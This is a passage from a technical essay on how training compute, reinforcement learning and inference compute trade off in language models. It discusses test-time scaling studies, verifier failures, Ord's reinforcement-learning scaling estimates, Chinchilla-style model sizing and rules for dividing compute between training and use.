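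The bands also introduce error. Two models from bands a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by about 3 to 32 times, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates made by outsiders. A range of roughly 4 to 14 therefore summarizes the GPQA-diamond result more fairly than any single number.

Other tasks give different results. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that a band with a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger of the two gpt-oss models gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, so longer thinking by both widened the gap between them. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. These comparisons use only two levels of thinking effort for each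 model, but they fit the pattern in Snell and colleagues' experiment, where extra thinking was a better substitute for training when the smaller model could already manage the problems.

How a model uses its tokens can matter as much as how many it uses. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on GPQA-diamond and three recent problem sets from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They compared majority voting over all attempts with voting over only the shortest or only the longest, and also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers and extends them in parallel.

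No method was best for every model. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B solved 83% of the problems with majority voting but only 33% with beam search, although the two methods used similar numbers of tokens. Voting over only the shortest attempts also scored 83% with Qwen3-235B, but with the smaller Qwen3-32B it scored 40%, against 90% for voting over all attempts. Each score comes from 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, far less than the 50-point gaps here. Beam search's accuracy mostly stayed level or fell as it kept more partial answers.

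Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model handles long reasoning. In DeepSeek's R1, shorter traces were more often correct on both easy and hard problems. In Qwen3-32B, shorter traces were better on easy problems, but on hard ones long traces were correct 45% of the time, compared with 22% for short ones. When compute is plentiful, they recommend a majority vote over many attempts. When it is scarce, they recommend a single attempt for models like Qwen3-32B and the shortest of many attempts for the rest.

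Stopping early probably saves fewer tokens than the reported counts suggest. For DAPO-32B, keeping the shortest attempts took 4,300 tokens in total, compared with 45,400 for majority voting. But the longest attempt kept was 3,000 tokens. If all eight attempts ran in parallel until that one finished, they would have produced more than 20,000 tokens, including those in the abandoned attempts.

Unlike Snell and colleagues, they conclude that the best method doesn't depend on the difficulty of the problem. The findings are compatible because the earlier experiment let a model revise its answers, and none of the four methods in the later one does this.

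### Plateaus and unreliable verifiers

In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after some number of tokens, so there is no exchange rate past that point. The plateau now starts at larger token counts on most of the benchmarks. The analysis covers only single runs, so repeated sampling might extend the trade further.

A plateau can also come from the test itself, if a limit on tokens, turns or time stops the model while it is still making progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. Models could also keep working after submitting an answer and then submit another.

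On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, scores kept rising well beyond the usual token limits. On Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers allowed 5 million tokens instead of the usual limit of about 64,000. Newer models usually reached higher scores with the large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate the difference between two generations. In one version of the experiment, the models were told whether each submission was correct, which made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. This feedback is equivalent to a perfect verifier, which most users don't have.

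For some small models, longer reasoning brings little benefit even with generous length limits. In *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026), small models that wrote out long reasoning still scored below larger models that answered in a few words, and the larger models were also faster. After a long chain of reasoning, the small models often failed to give the final answer in the required form.

Repeated sampling also helps less when no program can check the answers. With Llama 3 8B on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best practical method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting fails here because a correct answer that turns up rarely doesn't change which answer is most common. An exchange rate based on coverage therefore doesn't apply to users who have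 to rely on voting.

The problem persists in recent models. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra without access to the reference answers changed the score by between −0.2 and +0.5 points and used three times as many tokens. Using the reference answers to pick the best run for each task added 4.5 points, so the runs included better outputs that the combining methods failed to find.

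A verifier trained on one model's solutions can fail on another's. Snell and colleagues found that PaLM 2's solutions easily misled a verifier trained on GPT-4's, probably because the two models write differently, so they had to train their own. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes the same weakness in step-by-step verifiers. Automatic tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

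### Release dates and logarithmic axes

Newer models often have better data and methods as well as more training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's training bands mix models released at different times. If the more heavily trained models are newer on average, some of the 14-fold difference in tokens comes from better data and methods. Comparing the two gpt-oss models avoids this problem because OpenAI released them on the same day.

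Comparisons can mislead even more when the newer model also uses more compute per question. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in a high-compute configuration. Its predecessor, o1, had reached 32%. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. The published results didn't compare the two at the same cost, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. The scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from longer thinking.

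The chart of these results made the difference in cost look small because its horizontal axis was logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor. Suppose a model scores 50% at a cost of $1 per question and gains ten points with each tenfold increase in spending. Reaching 80% then costs $1,000 per question, $900 of it for the last ten points. Ord notes the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose score on hard mathematics problems rises in a straight line only because the token axis is logarithmic.

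Curves of equal performance have the same drawback. If the GPQA-diamond slope of 1.16 held over a thousandfold cut in training compute, each question would take about 3,000 times as many tokens, even though the slope looks close to an even trade.

Ord suggests looking for a steeper slope or a higher plateau on these charts as signs of real progress. A curve that only moves to the left shows the same performance at a constant fraction of the cost. Testing one model at several levels of thinking makes these differences visible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this for a newer set of interactive puzzles, plotting each model's scores against the cost per task. The curves typically flatten as thinking time increases.

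Moving to the left can still matter a lot in practice. In January 2025, Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, so o3's thousandfold disadvantage would take about five years to disappear. Ruiloba Portilla later estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 19 months.

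## Deciding between more reinforcement learning and longer thinking

So far, training compute has mostly meant pre-training. Developers of reasoning models also have to decide how much compute to spend on reinforcement learning, a third budget alongside pre-training and inference. They spend it once, during training, but much of the gain appears only when the finished model writes longer reasoning traces, which use extra compute for every answer.

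### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a large run of this kind. The model attempts each problem 128 times, writing a reasoning trace and an answer each time, and a checker scores every attempt. Training compares each score with the average for that problem. If 32 of the 128 are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The update makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely.

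The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt's score equals the average. Microsoft AI therefore trained only on problems that the model solved in 10–80% of its attempts. Even then, the method yields little information per operation. Late in the run, an attempt could reach 128,000 tokens, so 128 attempts at one problem could take up to 16 million tokens and return only 128 scores.

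The developers began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt and doubled it in stages. For most of the run they also penalised long traces, though only lightly on problems the model seldom solved. Such training can improve a model's reasoning at a given length and also teach it to make use of longer traces.

### Separating better reasoning from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much of the improvement in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 came at a fixed trace length and how much came from longer traces. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had trained further. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different trace lengths and found the point on it that matched the older model's trace length. The increase from the older model's score to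 that point is the gain at a fixed length, and the remaining increase, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, comes from longer traces.

| Benchmark | Gain at the older model's length | Further gain from longer traces | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

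On MATH, the longest traces were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier tested Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking switched off and attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to longer thinking. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so the researchers counted some of the effect of length as an effect of training.

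The split also depends on the order of the steps. Ord added the training before the length. Had he started with length, making the older model write 30 times as much would probably have gained little, since it hadn't learned to use the space, and he would have attributed nearly all the improvement to reinforcement learning. His figures are therefore best read as the share of the improvement that users pay for with each answer.

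### Ord's ten-thousandfold estimate

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both were logarithmic and covered about two orders of magnitude. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), compared the slopes:

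- 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
- 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Performance improves about half as much with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute as with each tenfold increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% should therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. For smaller steps, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute helps about as much as tripling inference compute.

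The exact figure depends on the shape of the curve. If the score rises in a straight line, at 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4,300. If it follows an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle, the factor is about 11,000. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, which implies a similar factor of between 4,500 and 7,400 for the same 60-point gain.

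As a further check, Ord compared OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as it gave o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. On two other benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The second comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

One possible reason for the shallow slope is that reasoning traces get longer during training. In DeepSeek's R1, they grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then have half the slope, plotted against the logarithm of compute, that it would have if trace length stayed constant.

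### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

A poor exchange rate matters little while the reinforcement learning budget is small compared with pre-training. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction r of the pre-training compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). At r = 1%, the total rises by only 9%. When the two budgets are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

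By the same figures, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds 9r to total compute, measured in units of pre-training compute. The alternative, increasing inference about 3.2 times, adds 2.2 times the compute the model would otherwise use for inference over its working life. As a rough rule, then, more training uses less compute than longer thinking when lifetime inference would otherwise exceed about 4.2r.

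| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total training compute after a tenfold increase | Lifetime inference above which the increase takes less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 4% of pre-training |
| 3.75% | 1.3 times | 16% of pre-training |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 42% of pre-training |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 4.2 times pre-training |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 42 times pre-training |

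*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's R1-Zero at the level in the second row. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the fourth row by July 2025. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the threshold in that row is about 275 trillion tokens. A service that gives 100 million answers a day, each with 20,000 tokens of reasoning, generates that many in a little over four months. Heavy use can therefore still justify the training, provided the model doesn't also start writing longer traces.

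Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute after GPT-5, with no cheap growth after that. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of capabilities roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's speed-up may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later. That would fit Ord's account, in which a developer gains quickly when it starts from a low base, but other changes at Anthropic could also explain the speed-up.

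### From ten thousand to a million

Ord then asked how much more reinforcement learning would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. He assumed that 100 times more training was worth 1,000 times more inference. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, it would need 1,000², or a million, times more compute.

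He cites Jones for the first step, but Jones found that in Hex, each tenfold cut in training takes 15 times more search. A hundredfold cut then takes 15² = 225 times more, and squaring that gives about 50,000. If a tenfold cut in training takes k times more inference, the final figure is k⁴, so a small error in k becomes a much larger one in the result.

| Rate assumed | k | Inference worth 100 times more training | Reinforcement learning worth the same |
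|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond, if model size and data shrink together | 4.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| An even trade | 10 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Hex | 15 | 225 times | 50,000 times |
| Ord's assumption | 32 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The million is therefore at the high end of a range that spans more than three orders of magnitude. But the lower figure for Hex doesn't make reinforcement learning a good substitute for pre-training. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, a 50,000-fold increase multiplies total training compute by about 500, compared with 100 for the larger pre-training run. If the two budgets start equal, it multiplies the total by 25,000. These calculations assume that a slope measured over four orders of magnitude on one mathematics test would continue, and that it applies to general ability.

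### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, consisting of a few data points on charts without numbers on the axis. It also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost, and that methods and tasks have probably improved since. For example, it cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which the best recipe has more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common older method.

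If the slope doubled, reinforcement learning would be as effective as inference, so Ord's 10,000 would become 100, and the 50,000 based on Hex would become 225. In the fourth row of the earlier table, the threshold would fall from 4.2 times pre-training compute to 1. However, Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficient o1's training was, so the doubling may not apply to o1.

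Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that more inference often seems the more efficient choice when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs. But it disputes how long the cost to users will last, because the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

A reader raised another objection in an online discussion of Ord's essay. If 10,000 times more reinforcement learning is worth only 100 times more inference, a model fresh from pre-training should match the finished one when it gets 100 times more inference, which seems implausible. More inference eventually stops helping, and the reader argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. Ord replied that enabling longer traces is indeed the main benefit of this training, so users still have to pay for the inference. That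 is reasonable, but it means the 10,000 figure applies only to models that have already learned to use long traces.

Whether a base model can catch up with a trained one by sampling more depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, then gave both the trained and base models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained models usually did better with one attempt, but the base models often solved more problems with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training one model raised its success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The case for more reinforcement learning over more sampling is therefore strongest for tasks where the base model almost never succeeds, and for users who have no verifier to identify a rare correct attempt.

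### What the scaling studies add

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They describe each run with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets the curve's steepness. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training correctly predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

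In their 16,000-hour runs, the best recipe had a B of about 2. By the formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes about four times as much compute. The ceiling was a pass rate of about 61% on their mathematics problems. A developer near the ceiling gains little by continuing the same run and has to change something else. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 52% to 61%. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

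Developers' own reports show scores rising through long reinforcement learning runs without an obvious ceiling. Microsoft AI describes scores that rose linearly with the logarithm of training over thousands of steps, but it raised the token limit 16-fold during that training, so its curves combine the effects of more training and longer thinking. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a penalty on thinking time produced an unusual pattern on some tests, including AIME. The model first improved by thinking longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its traces again. Some of the gain can therefore come without higher costs for users.

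Two later studies tested whether such trends continue as compute increases. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to 200 steps of training, then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. One run stayed closer to the line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that ten times more training compute added 241 Elo in one video game and 224 in another. Their forecasts held for up to 100 times more compute. These gains are close to the 220 Elo that Neumann and Gros found for board games, so steady gains for each tenfold increase in compute are not limited to language models.

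Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how to divide a training budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained small language models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations as a reasoning trace, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. More pre-training raised scores at the same amount of reinforcement learning and made each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning more valuable. From a fitted model, they estimate that the best share for reinforcement learning is about 20% of the total for a language model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same effect of pre-training.

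Those shares apply to a user who takes a single answer. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made some correct moves likely that the model had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones. A developer who can easily check many attempts should therefore put less compute into reinforcement learning than one who needs the first answer to be right.

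Longer thinking isn't always an alternative to more reinforcement learning, either. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving once they thought for about as long as their longest training traces. Such a model needs another round of reinforcement learning, with longer traces, before it can benefit from thinking longer. Tillman believes that some models from the past year keep improving well beyond their training lengths, though perhaps only in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. Their developers can train on shorter attempts, which use less compute, and reserve the longest thinking for users who need it.

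## Choosing model size and training length from expected use

For the same training compute, a developer can train a large model on a moderate amount of text or a small model on much more. The small model uses fewer operations per token, so the best choice depends on how much people will use the model.

### The Chinchilla rule

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance for training alone. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and recorded each model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so lower is better. They fitted this formula to the results:

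L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training.

With training compute fixed at 6ND, doubling the model's size halves the data it can be trained on. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where a 1% increase in either size or data would reduce the loss equally. Because α and β are similar, size and data should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times more compute means roughly 3.2 times more of each. For the same increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended 5.5 times more parameters and only 1.8 times more data.

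To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

The coefficients first published with the formula don't actually give that ratio. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is

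L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which implies about 20. The ratio isn't a constant of nature, though. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by DeepSeek that found a lower ratio was best with higher-quality data.

### Adding the cost of use

Twenty tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fixed the loss and minimised the compute for training and use together:

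6ND + 2N·D_use

D_use is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its working life. No general formula gives the best N and D, so Sardana and colleagues found them numerically. But their equations do give a simple condition that the best model must meet:

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_use/(3D))

If nobody uses the model, the bracket equals 1 and the condition is the same as Chinchilla's. The more people use the model, the larger the size penalty should be relative to the data penalty, so the model should be smaller and trained for longer.

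The table applies this condition to models that match Chinchilla's loss, using the corrected coefficients. The last column gives the lifetime use at which each size takes the least total compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Best for lifetime use of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | close to zero |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 2.1 trillion tokens |
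| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 9.4 trillion tokens |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 811 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 trillion tokens |

Halving the model from 70 to 35 billion parameters increases training compute by 30% and halves the compute needed to generate each token. The savings equal the extra training compute after 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that gives 100 million answers a day, each with 20,000 tokens of reasoning, generates that many in less than two days. After about ten weeks it has generated 140 trillion tokens, and the 20-billion-parameter model has used 63% less compute in total than the 70-billion one.

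Sardana and colleagues' own examples show smaller savings because they assume less use. A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use can save 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. Sardana and colleagues used the original coefficients, so their starting model was already trained on 52 tokens per parameter.

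Minimising dollars instead of operations favours a much smaller model trained on far more tokens. Processors typically run at around half their peak speed in training, but can run at about 1% when generating tokens one at a time for a few users. Each operation then costs far more in use than in training. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model over 5 trillion tokens of use, the model that needs the least compute has 16.4 billion parameters and 3.27 trillion training tokens. The cheapest has 8.58 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, and costs $4.5 million in total, compared with $10.8 million for the Chinchilla-style model. A busy service can use its processors more efficiently by handling many requests together, so its cheapest model would be somewhat larger.

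### Tokens per parameter in current models

Developers now train most models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent models had reached 20 times the Chinchilla ratio by 2025. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for the MIRI Technical Governance Team estimates that model size is falling by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule would give.

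The table's figures for the first three models come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. The rest come from the developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon*.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Per active parameter | Per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
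| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion | 2,800 | 82 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 2026 | 10.5 trillion | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 2026 | 10.5 trillion | 2,700 | 330 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 21.9 trillion | 680 | 630 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2026 | 5.0 trillion | 5,700 | 4,700 |

For mixtures of experts, the number of training tokens per active parameter can be more than 30 times the number per total parameter. The number of active parameters determines the compute per token, but the inactive ones also store knowledge. Neither ratio is therefore directly comparable with Chinchilla's 20, which came from models that use all their weights for every token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash doesn't even have a single active-parameter count, because it uses 16 billion parameters when it writes a token and 8 billion when it reads one. Its developers chose this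 design because AI agents read far more text than they write.

The smallest models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, which is 1,125 tokens per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. A developer who has already assembled the data can reuse it for the whole family, so Alibaba probably didn't arrive at the higher ratio by calculating expected use.

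The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much use would justify a model's size and training data. For K2-Horizon 32B, it gives about 180 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. This estimate is rough because the model's data and design differ from those used to fit the coefficients.

### How far overtraining can go

Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments mostly stayed below 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. As the ratio rose, loss kept falling and average benchmark accuracy kept rising. But only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 6 billion, reached only 20. They also found that a formula fitted only to ordinary training runs overestimates the benefit of extra data at high ratios.

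One reason may be that the Chinchilla formula adds the penalties for size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact, and that increasing size and data together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. A small model therefore gains less from more data than a large one. Their formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

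L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

For runs with more data than any used for fitting, this cut the average prediction error from 1.98% to 0.88% on one set of models and from 1.44% to 0.58% on another. Despite these seemingly small differences, the two formulas' estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter can differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest current models. The worked table above is therefore more reliable about the direction of the effect than about the exact sizes.

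Even the original formula sets a minimum model size for reaching a given loss, because more data cannot remove the penalty for small size. Under the corrected coefficients, a model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters can never match Chinchilla's loss. That is 15% of Chinchilla's size; de Vries had earlier estimated the limit at about 30%. Sardana and colleagues saw no sign of a limit in their experiments, but a loss that is still falling may level off above the target. Ruiloba Portilla also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which common tasks took up a small model's capacity and left too little for rare, complex ones, however much data the model received.

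Training data can also run out. In experiments with limited text, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the harm from repeating the text grew faster than the number of repetitions. With enough compute, training a larger model with fewer repetitions worked better. A developer without enough fresh text may therefore need a larger model than expected use alone would justify.

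### Dividing total compute between training and use

Changing the model's size is only one way to trade training against inference. Ege Erdil worked out a more general rule for Epoch AI in 2024, which needs only the exchange rate. Suppose that β orders of magnitude more training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute at equal performance. Starting from totals T for training and I for inference, a developer can then move along the curve of equal performance by changing t in

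10^(−βt)·T + 10^(αt)·I.

If the starting point is already the cheapest, changing t slightly in either direction must not reduce this sum. Its slope at t = 0 is therefore zero, which gives

αI = βT, and so T/(T + I) = α/(α + β).

If increasing training compute by some factor reduces the inference compute needed by the same factor, total compute is lowest when the two are equal. Erdil gives the example of a company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. With ten times more training, it needs only a tenth of the inference, so it can do the same work with 10 + 10 = 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101.

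If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces two of inference compute, the best share for training is two-thirds of the total. A company that has split 300 zettaFLOP equally between training and inference could raise training to 189 and cut inference to 95, saving 17 zettaFLOP without losing performance.

At Jones's rate for Hex, α is 1.18 and β is 1, so training should take 54% of total compute. The estimates of 4.5 to 14 times more inference for the GPQA-diamond science questions put training's share at 40% to 54%, and the rate of 100 for repeated sampling with verification that takes little compute puts it at 67%. These shares are fairly similar even though the exchange rates differ widely. One kind of compute would be ten times the other only if the exponents differed by a factor of ten. OpenAI's reported usage at the time also suggested a rough balance between training and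 inference.

The rule depends only on the exchange rate near the company's actual position, so it still works if the rate changes further along the curve. But training's share of total compute then changes too. In the worked table of models matching Chinchilla's loss, that share is 75% for the 50-billion-parameter model at the level of use that suits it best, 54% for the 35-billion one and 26% for the 20-billion one. Near the minimum size, cutting inference further takes an enormous amount of training. At 20 billion parameters, the local rate is already about 800 times more training for a tenfold cut in inference. Erdil thought rough parity was most likely to fail this way, with inference taking most of the compute because developers had used up every known way of reducing it.

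### How the number of queries changes the choice

Let V be the number of queries over the model's life and i the compute for each, so that I = V·i. The exchange rate keeps T^α·i^β constant at equal performance, and Erdil's rule requires V·i = (β/α)·T. Combining the two gives

- training compute proportional to V^(β/(α+β)), and
- compute per query proportional to V^(−α/(α+β)).

The shares of training and inference don't depend on V, because total inference rises in step with training. With an even trade, a hundred times more queries call for ten times more training and a tenth of the compute per query. At Jones's rate, they call for 8.3 times more training and a twelfth of the compute per query. An illustration with an even trade:

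| Queries over the model's life | Training compute | Compute per query |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10²³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹² | 10²⁵ | 10¹³ |

Total compute grows only tenfold from each row to the next while the number of queries grows a hundredfold. Epoch AI uses the same relationship to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale. If training and inference compute trade off evenly, a company that doubles both quadruples its output, because it can run twice as many copies of a model that is twice as efficient.

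A mass-market chatbot belongs at the bottom of the table. If it will use 10²⁵ operations to answer its users, doubling a training run of 10²⁴ operations could save about 5 × 10²⁴ of them. A mathematician who wants one hard proof might expect the search for it to take 10¹⁸ operations, or about 16 million tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model. The same extra training would save 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, one two-millionth of the operations it requires, so the mathematician should run a longer search instead.

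However, the rule doesn't work for planning a whole system around that one proof. For a single query, the table's pattern gives 10¹⁹ operations each for training and inference. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much training suits a model with about 300 million parameters, which almost certainly couldn't prove a hard theorem however long it searched. Epoch AI expects the tradeoff to hold over only a few orders of magnitude. People with rare, difficult problems therefore depend on models that more common uses have paid for.

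Developers also have to choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it. With an even trade, a forecast off by a factor of four in either direction leads to 25% more compute than necessary, and one off by a factor of ten leads to 74% more. A moderate error is therefore tolerable. Sardana and colleagues add that demand may depend on the model's size, because smaller models respond faster and may attract more users.

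### Planning for repeated sampling

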